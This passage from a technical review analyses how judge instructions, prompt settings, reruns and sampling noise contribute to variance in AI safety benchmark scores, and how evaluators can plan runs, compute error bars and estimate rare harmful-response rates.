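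*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested 12 versions of the judge's instructions on six models' responses to the 400 requests in the HarmBench benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge. Of the 28,812 judgments, 4.6% were unreadable. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate varied the most across versions, with a range of 24.2 points. The range was 18.6 points for GLM-5, 17.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.8 for Kimi K2.5, 4.2 for MiniMax M2 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

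The study does not report variance shares, but they can be calculated from its table of 72 rates. The tested model accounts for 71% of the variance, the judge's instructions for 18% and their interaction for 11%. The interaction arises because changing the instructions shifted some models' scores much more than others', so models with similar scores could swap ranks. In 83.6% of resamples of the requests, whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated safer depended on which version of the instructions the judge used.

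Copyright requests account for most of this sensitivity. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, and their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points between instructions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests were also the least stable in Larsen's analysis of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, 57% of the 20 responses to a copyright request had the same label, compared with 99% for requests about self-harm. The two results suggest that unclear definitions of harm increase both sampling noise and judge effects, although they are not independent, since Larsen took 385 of the 876 requests from HarmBench.

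The HarmBench study has no repeats. Each model gave one response per request at temperature zero, and the judge graded the same responses under all 12 sets of instructions. Any chance variation in the responses therefore shifts all of a model's scores together and counts as a difference between models. Inconsistency in the judge, which also ran at temperature zero, counts as an effect of the instructions. But this inconsistency cannot explain much of the largest effect, which was on DeepSeek V3. Even if every label were an independent random draw, noise would make up only about 6% of the variance between that model's 12 scores.

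A second experiment in the study used three judge models, each with only some of the instructions. The average harmful-response rate was 14.2% with GLM-5 as the judge, 8.6% with MiniMax M2 and 7.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5 was given the four instructions that had also produced high rates in the first experiment. With those four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 17.0%, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two, even though its overall average was higher. MiniMax M2 was also about three points more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the instructions were the same.

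### Settings, auditors and what the remainder contains

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, varied how the evaluator questions the tested model. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with four prompt templates, three decoding settings (greedy and temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7) and zero, three or five worked examples. They scored either the model's written answer or the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. This produced 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. The table shows the published variance shares for written answers on four of the benchmarks. The remainder is 100% minus those shares.

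| Benchmark | Model | Settings | Interactions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% | 23.2% |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% | 14.9% |
| XSTest (excessive refusal) | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% | 14.6% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the settings mattered more than the choice of model. On XSTest, different settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models.

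The remainder combines sampling noise with interactions that the fitted model leaves out, such as the one between temperature and the number of examples, so it does not measure the share due to seeds alone. The analysis cannot separate the two because it has only one score per combination, and at temperatures above zero that score is already an average over five seeds. Noise is probably the smaller part. With about 295 items and five seeds, its standard deviation would be at most 1.3 points, whereas a single model's scores on these benchmarks ranged over 32 to 55 points across all settings.

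Part of the variance attributed to the settings came from answers that the parser could not read. One template asked the model to reason step by step, and in the worst case the parser could read only 48% of the answers on ToxiGen and 60% on XSTest. After Li and colleagues removed combinations with many unreadable answers, the settings accounted for 1.7 times as much variance as the model on XSTest, down from 2.4 times.

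The results may also depend on model size. In a smaller test with four combinations of settings, the range of scores on XSTest was 35 points for Qwen2.5-7B but 7 for the 32-billion-parameter version. For Yi-1.5, it was 14 points with 9 billion parameters and 2 with 34 billion. On TruthfulQA, however, the range was wider for the larger version of each model.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, studied a test in which another AI model, the auditor, plays the user and tries to provoke unsafe behavior over several turns. A judge then rates the conversation. They tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, each with and without its tendency to refuse. Up to four models served as auditor and as judge, and every combination ran ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios.

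The reported partial eta-squared is 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. A factor's partial eta-squared is its sum of squares divided by that sum plus the remainder, so the three values have different denominators and are not shares of the total variance. On a common denominator, the tested model accounts for about 38% of the variance, the auditor for 14%, the judge for 12% and the remainder for 36%. These figures are approximate because the design was unbalanced, with no auditor or judge weaker than the tested model.

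The analysis includes no interaction terms, so the remainder combines interactions with the noise between the ten runs. Interactions probably make up a large part of it. The same conversion gives a remainder of about 8% for the normal models and 18% for the modified ones when each group is analyzed alone. Pooling the two groups could not raise the remainder to 36% unless changing the auditor or judge affected them differently. Because each combination was run ten times, adding interaction terms could separate the interactions from the noise.

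Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores settle to within about one point after ten runs, based on how far averages of one to nine runs were from the average of all ten. For the normal models, the typical distance was 8.3 points for one run and 0.9 for nine. But the nine-run average has to be close to the ten-run average because they share nine runs. If single runs are typically over 8 points from the long-run value, an average of ten independent runs would typically be almost 3 points from it. Differences of 5 points between models, which are at the low end of those Gautam and colleagues want to detect, are therefore less certain than the paper suggests.

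### A quarter of the variance left unexplained

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, 2025) has more repeats than any of the safety studies, although its six tasks test reasoning, coding and writing. It compared ten reasoning strategies on one model and, separately, 12 models using one strategy. It ran every combination 30 times without fixed seeds, mostly at temperature 0.7.

The analysis divided the variance of scores on single items by adding terms in a fixed order. It started with the benchmark, the system (a strategy or a model) and their interaction, then added item difficulty, the interaction between system and item, the run, and the number of tokens used. The run explained only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, but 24.8% and 26.7%, respectively, remained unexplained.

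Most of that remainder is probably ordinary noise in single responses. The run effect measures only shifts that affect a whole run, such as every answer in run 7 being slightly worse than usual. If a model had an even chance of solving each item, independently in every run, its answers would be as unpredictable as possible, but the gains and losses would nearly cancel within each run, so the run effect would be tiny.

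The order of the terms supports this reading. Once the analysis accounts for each combination of system and item, only variation between its 30 repeats is left. If the fitted model gives every combination its own average, the run effect, the token effect and the remainder all describe noise between repeats. Together they come to about 32% for strategies and 28% for models. That noise includes randomness in the serving system and, on one task, in a judge model.

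With 50 to 109 items per task, chance would produce a run effect of about 0.3% to 0.4% of the total variance even if all responses were independent. The rest of the 0.6% and 1.2% run effects may come from something that affects many responses in a run at once, such as a change on the provider's servers.

Potamitis describes the remainder as variance that no observed factor explains, and says that rerun noise does not drive the variance. This is correct for shifts of whole runs, but it does not mean that repeated responses vary by only about 1%.

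### Matching the studies before comparing them

The studies decompose different outputs, and noise ends up in a different place in each.

| Study | Output | Repeats | Where the noise goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Label of one response | Five seeds per temperature | Flip rate, which combines model, server and judge |
| Messing | Average rating of fixed responses | Up to eight verdicts per response | Judge noise has its own term; the model's noise is part of the item term |
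| *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* | Harmful-response rate over 400 requests | None | The model's noise counts as a model effect, the judge's as an effect of its instructions |
| Li and colleagues | Score over about 295 items | Five seeds, averaged before the analysis | Remainder, with some interactions |
| Gautam and colleagues | Score over eight scenarios | Ten runs | Remainder, with all interactions |
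| Potamitis | Score on one item in one run | 30 runs | Mostly the remainder |

Noise accounts for a large part of the variation in single responses. ReasonBENCH suggests a share of 28% to 32%. In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, two responses to the same request got different labels about 12% to 13% of the time, while two responses to randomly chosen requests would do so about a third of the time. Noise would therefore account for 35% to 41% of the disagreement. The two estimates are fairly close, although they come from different tasks and the variance in ReasonBENCH also includes differences between systems.

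Noise accounts for a small part of the variation in a whole benchmark score if judge settings are among the factors. The upper limits derived above for its share are about 7% from Larsen's two judges, 13% from Messing's figures and 6% for DeepSeek V3 on HarmBench. The 13% and 6% limits cover only noise in the judge. All three limits apply to single-turn requests, and the 7% and 6% come from scores over at least 400 requests. The limits do not apply to agents, short tests or tests with very rare failures.

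The share of variance explained by the tested model ranges from 2% on ToxiGen to 71% on HarmBench. Much of this gap comes from how different the tested models were from each other. On HarmBench, Gautam and colleagues tested six models, deliberately including some that rarely refuse, and average harmful-response rates ranged from 1.6% to 26.2%. On ToxiGen, Li and colleagues compared three models of similar size with similar average scores, so the choice of model could explain little of the variance.

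The range of prompts matters just as much. Messing's figure of 2.7% for prompt wording on MMLU leaves out a fifth wording. That wording did not tell the model to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and were cut off. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. The large share attributed to settings in *SafetyRepro* comes partly from a template with the same kind of problem.

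The wording of judge instructions had almost no effect on its own in Messing's analysis, but it changed a HarmBench score by 24 points. These results do not necessarily conflict. The HarmBench comparison used a single judge, so its result combines the average effect of wording with the interaction between wording and judge, which was large in Messing's data.

Published results differ on whether the choice of judge model matters more than the judge's instructions. In Messing's published shares, the judge has by far the largest effect. On HarmBench, changing the judge model while keeping the same instructions moved the average rate by about three points, while changing the instructions moved it by up to 12 points. The two studies used different judges, requests and instructions, and neither measured how accurate the judges were. Running several judges with every version of the instructions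 on the same HarmBench responses could settle the question for that benchmark.

The studies also found different effects of temperature. In Larsen's tests, the average flip rate fell from 19.4% at temperature 1 to 7.8% at temperature 0. Potamitis found that scores varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Larsen ran models locally and limited responses to 512 tokens. Potamitis used hosted models and strategies that can call the model many times for one answer, which gave small differences more chances to grow. Some of those strategies also make random choices of their own. These differences in setup could explain the gap, but neither study tested the same task under both setups.

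## Using the shares to decide what to run, report and trust

An evaluator who has estimated the configuration variance and the noise variance can predict how precise a planned evaluation will be before paying for it. If the evaluator draws V configurations at random, runs each one R times with fresh seeds and averages all the scores,

variance of the average = configuration variance / V + noise variance / (V × R)

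In the worked example, both variances were 4 squared percentage points. The table shows four ways to spend 12 runs.

| Configurations | Runs of each | Standard error of the average over all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.08 points |
| 3 | 4 | 1.29 points |
| 6 | 2 | 1.00 points |
| 12 | 1 | 0.82 points |

Repeats shrink only the second term, sampling noise, so even a million runs of one configuration would leave a standard error of 2 points. But if a product will use one known configuration, the evaluation only needs to estimate that configuration's harmful-response rate, and the first term, for configuration effects, disappears. Running that configuration 12 times then gives a standard error of √(4/12), or 0.58 points, and runs of other configurations would not improve the estimate.

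A short, complete list of configurations falls in between. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the formula for items drawn from a fixed benchmark. The same reasoning applies to configurations, so the first term shrinks by the fraction of the list that the evaluator has covered. Running 12 configurations once each gives a standard error of 0.71 points if 24 configurations matter, and 0.58 points if only those 12 do.

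The figure of 0.82 also assumes that the 12 configurations have unrelated effects. In a crossed design they share wordings and judges, so the variance from wording shrinks only with the number of wordings, and the variance from the judge only with the number of judges. Suppose the configuration variance of 4 consists of 1 for wording, 2 for the judge and 1 for their interaction, and the evaluator wants results that hold for other wordings and judges. Six wordings and two judges then give a variance of 1/6 + 2/2 + 1/12 + 4/12, where the last term is sampling noise, or a standard error of 1.26 points. Three wordings and four judges also take 12 runs but give a standard error of 1.12 points.

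Messing tested this kind of planning on 200 MMLU questions. The plan, based on a 30-question pilot, was to use up the remaining questions first and then add prompt wordings. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. Asking each question once with one prompt worked well until the questions ran out. Larger budgets then brought no improvement, and the pilot-based plan had about half the error.

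### When new items beat repeats

The same trade-off applies to items if the score is meant to describe more than the fixed list of items tested. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 99 programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times under each of two prompts. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by at most 14%. About 80% of problems ended in five passes or five failures, so there was little noise to average out. Repeats could probably narrow the interval more on a safety benchmark with many borderline requests, or at a higher temperature than the 0.3 used for most of these models.

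Repeats become more attractive when new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of responses per item as

R = √(noise variance × cost of an item / (variance between items × cost of a response))

On their benchmark, five responses per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a response. The formula also applies to configurations. If noise and configuration variance are equal, and writing and checking a new prompt wording costs as much as nine runs, three runs per wording would be best. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three repeats even when repeats add little precision, because the variance components can't be estimated without them.

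New items help most when they differ in kind from the existing ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a collection in which each template produces many variants. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points with 100 templates and 9.24 points with ten. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, so they missed the true value far more often with ten templates. For a test like Siren, a new sandbox environment may therefore help more than dozens of new scenarios in an old one.

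### Fixing a factor, averaging over it or reporting each level

An evaluator should fix a factor if the target fixes it, as when a product always uses the same system prompt. The evaluator can also fix a factor whose total index is near zero, at any convenient value within the range tested.

Averaging suits factors whose values are interchangeable, such as equivalent wordings of the judge's instructions. No single wording is of interest in itself, and a score that depended on one would be hard to compare with anyone else's. Each value should be weighted by how often it occurs in the setting the score is meant to describe, so a prompt that one user in ten will see should count for a tenth of the average.

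The evaluator should report each level of a factor separately when people will choose between the levels or when the levels differ in danger. In the earlier example, the harmful-response rate was 3% with the plain prompt and 15% with the permissive prompt, so the average of 9% describes neither. Separate results are also necessary if the factor interacts strongly with the tested model, because which of two models is safer may then depend on the level.

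Judges need more care, since averaging a strict judge with an accurate one only halves the strict judge's error. Messing recommends recalibrating or removing a judge whose average score is far from the others'. If judges disagree about particular items, a person should review those items. Neither pattern shows which judge is right. Finding that out requires a set of responses with trusted human labels.

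### Error bars from reruns alone

Many published error bars reflect only repeated runs of one configuration on one set of items. In the worked example, a 95% interval computed this way from 12 repeats extends 1.13 points either side of the score and would contain the average over all configurations only about 41% of the time. With 48 repeats, the interval would be half as wide and would contain that average only 22% of the time, because the extra repeats narrow the interval around the result for a single configuration.

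Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. Messing replaced the voters with one judge model and one prompt, and compared the result with the average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time.

Intervals based only on reruns can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents that work through a command line, and its leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing therefore treats rerun-only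 intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

Pooling all responses as if they were independent causes a different error. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals from 495 pooled runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed list. With intervals that allowed for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate. For comparisons between models, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recommends resampling whole prompts, each with every model's responses, so that difficulty shared across models narrows the interval.

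### Choosing the best of several configurations

A developer who tries several configurations and publishes only the best score benefits from both sources of variance. If K scores vary independently and normally around the same mean, the best one beats that mean on average by

expected maximum of K standard normal draws × standard deviation of a score

The first factor is 0.56 for two scores, 1.63 for 12 and 2.00 for 27. In the worked example, a single run has a standard deviation of √8, or 2.83 points, so the safest-looking of 12 configurations would have a harmful-response rate about 4.6 points below the average.

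The variance components also predict the result of a rerun. Noise accounts for half of the variance, so about half of the advantage, 2.3 points, would disappear with new seeds. The other 2.3 points are a real effect of the chosen configuration. A developer who ships that configuration can fairly claim those points, but that gain doesn't apply to customers who write their own system prompt.

Messing cites a finding that 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before launch, and that only the best score became public. Some variants may have been better than others, so to measure luck alone, Messing simulated the best of 27 equally good entries on 4,676 matches. The winner gained 45 points on the site's Elo rating scale from human votes, 56 with a single judge model and prompt, and 32 with an average over three judges and five prompts. With the number of votes a typical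 model has at launch, the projected gains were 10, 41 and 7 points. More votes average out the luck in human voting, but not the effect of a single judge configuration.

The simplest protection is to choose the configuration on one set of runs and publish its score from a new set. Using new test items in the second set is even better, since a prompt can happen to suit the old ones. The report should also state how many configurations the developer tried.

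### What to report

Official guidance on these questions is still incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft guide that concentrates on capabilities. A guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out refusal testing, agents and the interpretation of results. A reader can check and reuse a variance analysis of a safety score if the report includes:

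1. **Target:** whether the score describes one configuration or a range of them, and the listed items or all items of that kind.
2. **Factors:** the choices that varied, and the values of those that stayed fixed.
3. **Ranges:** every value of each factor and its weight, with the full text of the prompts.
4. **Repeats:** the number of runs per configuration, responses per item and verdicts per response, and whether configurations shared seeds.
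5. **Components with intervals:** the variances themselves as well as the shares, because planning a new study requires the variances.
6. **Serving details:** the dated model version, the provider or hardware, the dates of the runs and any settings that the service ignored.

For the worked example, the main result might read: "The average harmful-response rate was 9% (standard error 0.65 points) over 12 randomly drawn configurations with four runs each. Configuration and noise each had a variance of 4 squared points, so the seed share was 50% (95% interval 22% to 78%)."

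Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting the variance between runs on each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix or restrict than one that fails on different tasks each time. Severity matters because a score can count a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each.

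### Rare harms and variance

The main objection to the method is that variance is the wrong measure of danger. Suppose an evaluator uses two configurations equally often, with harmful-response rates of 0.1% and 1%. The choice of configuration explains only 0.4% of the variance in single-response labels, yet a harmful response is ten times as likely under the second configuration as under the first. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful response is 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher rate.

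Part of the problem is the choice of output. For a score over 1,000 responses, the same two configurations account for 79% of the variance. But variance depends on absolute differences, so a change from 50% to 50.9% would contribute as much as the change from 0.1% to 1%. It also doesn't depend on direction, so a configuration that lowers the rate by 0.9 points adds as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

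The evaluator can keep the method but analyse an output that reflects the danger. If the output is whether 100 tries include at least one harmful response, configuration explains 31% of the variance between batches instead of 0.4%. If the output is the logarithm of the long-run rate, every tenfold increase counts equally. Both outputs need far more responses than an ordinary score. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent responses with no failures.

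### Randomness as part of the risk

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to treating randomness as a nuisance. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over responses, and that testing only one response per prompt hides the dangerous part of that distribution. If a prompt has a probability q of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)^k. At a q of 1%, 16 tries give a 15% chance, but a greedy test records no risk for that prompt if the greedy response is safe.

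They call such prompts concealed risks and argue that these make up more of the total risk in stronger models. Their table lists one model's failure rate as 3% with greedy decoding and 28% with eight samples per prompt. But the caption describes these results as simulations, so they illustrate the argument but don't measure the size of the effect.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, first with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

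| Model | Greedy | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even rare judge errors matter a great deal. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests whose responses were all safe. If the error rate were the same for every model, these errors could account for part of each figure in the last column. They could not explain the whole table, because they would affect Olmo-3-7B as much as Llama-3.1-8B.

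Greedy testing can miss real risks, as Joshi and colleagues argue, but that is no reason to avoid reproducible software. With deterministic kernels, an evaluator can still sample 100 responses from 100 seeds and replay any harmful one exactly. Joshi and colleagues also accept determinism for regression tests and for investigating past failures. Greedy decoding can overstate risk too. If a prompt produces a harmful response in only 60% of samples and greedy decoding happens to give a harmful one, the test treats failure on that prompt as certain.

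The noise in a score and the risk to users also need different summaries, although the same repeated responses can supply both. The noise variance shows how much the measured rate would vary between reruns, and testing more responses reduces it. The harmful-response rate summarizes the risk by averaging over the random draws, and further testing does not make the model safer. Reporting a small seed share therefore doesn't hide the risk, as long as the report also gives the harmful-response rate under realistic sampling.

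Models with the same average failure rate can differ in how their failures are spread over prompts. After 100 tries per prompt, a model with a 1% chance of failing on each try will have failed at least once on about 63% of prompts, while a model that always fails on the same 1% of prompts and never on the rest will have failed on only that 1%. Sampling repeated responses to each prompt therefore helps describe the risk as well as estimate the noise.

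Brute-force sampling needs too many samples to measure very rare responses. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling: they shift the model's internal activations towards compliance, sample responses from this less safe version, and correct for the change. If a harmful response is 50 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, it counts as 1/50 of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's internals and token probabilities. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An analysis of single-response variance could easily miss this effect.

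Untested requests add further risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day, and that the risk often comes mainly from the few most dangerous queries. It extrapolates from the top 1% and top 0.1% of a 1,000-query test to the riskiest query among 100,000. It warns that the forecasts can depend on which queries are in the test.

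### Sensitivity measures for whole distributions

Another response to the objection is to replace variance with a measure that compares entire distributions. Fort, Klein and Lagnoux (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces*, note that Sobol indices describe only an input's effect on the average output. For a simulation with randomness, they treat the whole distribution of outputs at each input setting as the result. They compare two such distributions by their Wasserstein distance, which for equal numbers of runs means sorting both sets of outputs and comparing them in order. If three responses under one prompt have severity scores of 0, 1 and 2, and three under another have 0, 1 and 8, the differences between the sorted scores are 0, 0 and 6. The simplest version of the distance is the average of these differences, 2.

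One of their indices turns these distances into yes-or-no outputs:

1. Pick two reference configurations at random.
2. For every other configuration, check whether its distribution is at least as close to the first reference as the second reference is.
3. Calculate how much of the variance in these yes-or-no answers each factor explains.
4. Repeat with many pairs of references, and divide the average explained variance by the average total variance.

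The result lies between 0 and 1, like a Sobol index, but a factor can score highly by changing the spread or extremes of the output even if it doesn't change the average.

The standard design needs many runs because the analyst has to estimate a whole distribution at every setting. With N pairs of settings and n runs at each setting, it takes 2 × N × n runs for one factor, so 100 pairs and 50 runs per setting would require 10,000 runs. A rank-based method needs fewer because it reuses one set of N × n runs for all factors, and it was clearly more accurate in a test by Fort and colleagues with the same number of settings. But it gives only first-order indices and requires numerical inputs, so it could handle temperature but not judges or prompt wordings.

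For many safety benchmarks, the extra work of comparing whole distributions adds little, because the distribution of a yes-or-no label depends only on the harmful-response rate. The Wasserstein distance between labels with rates of 0.1% and 1% is 0.009, the same as between 50% and 50.9%, so it doesn't give rare harms extra weight. Distributional measures are more useful when the judge gives a severity score, because two configurations can have the same average severity while only one occasionally produces a catastrophic response.
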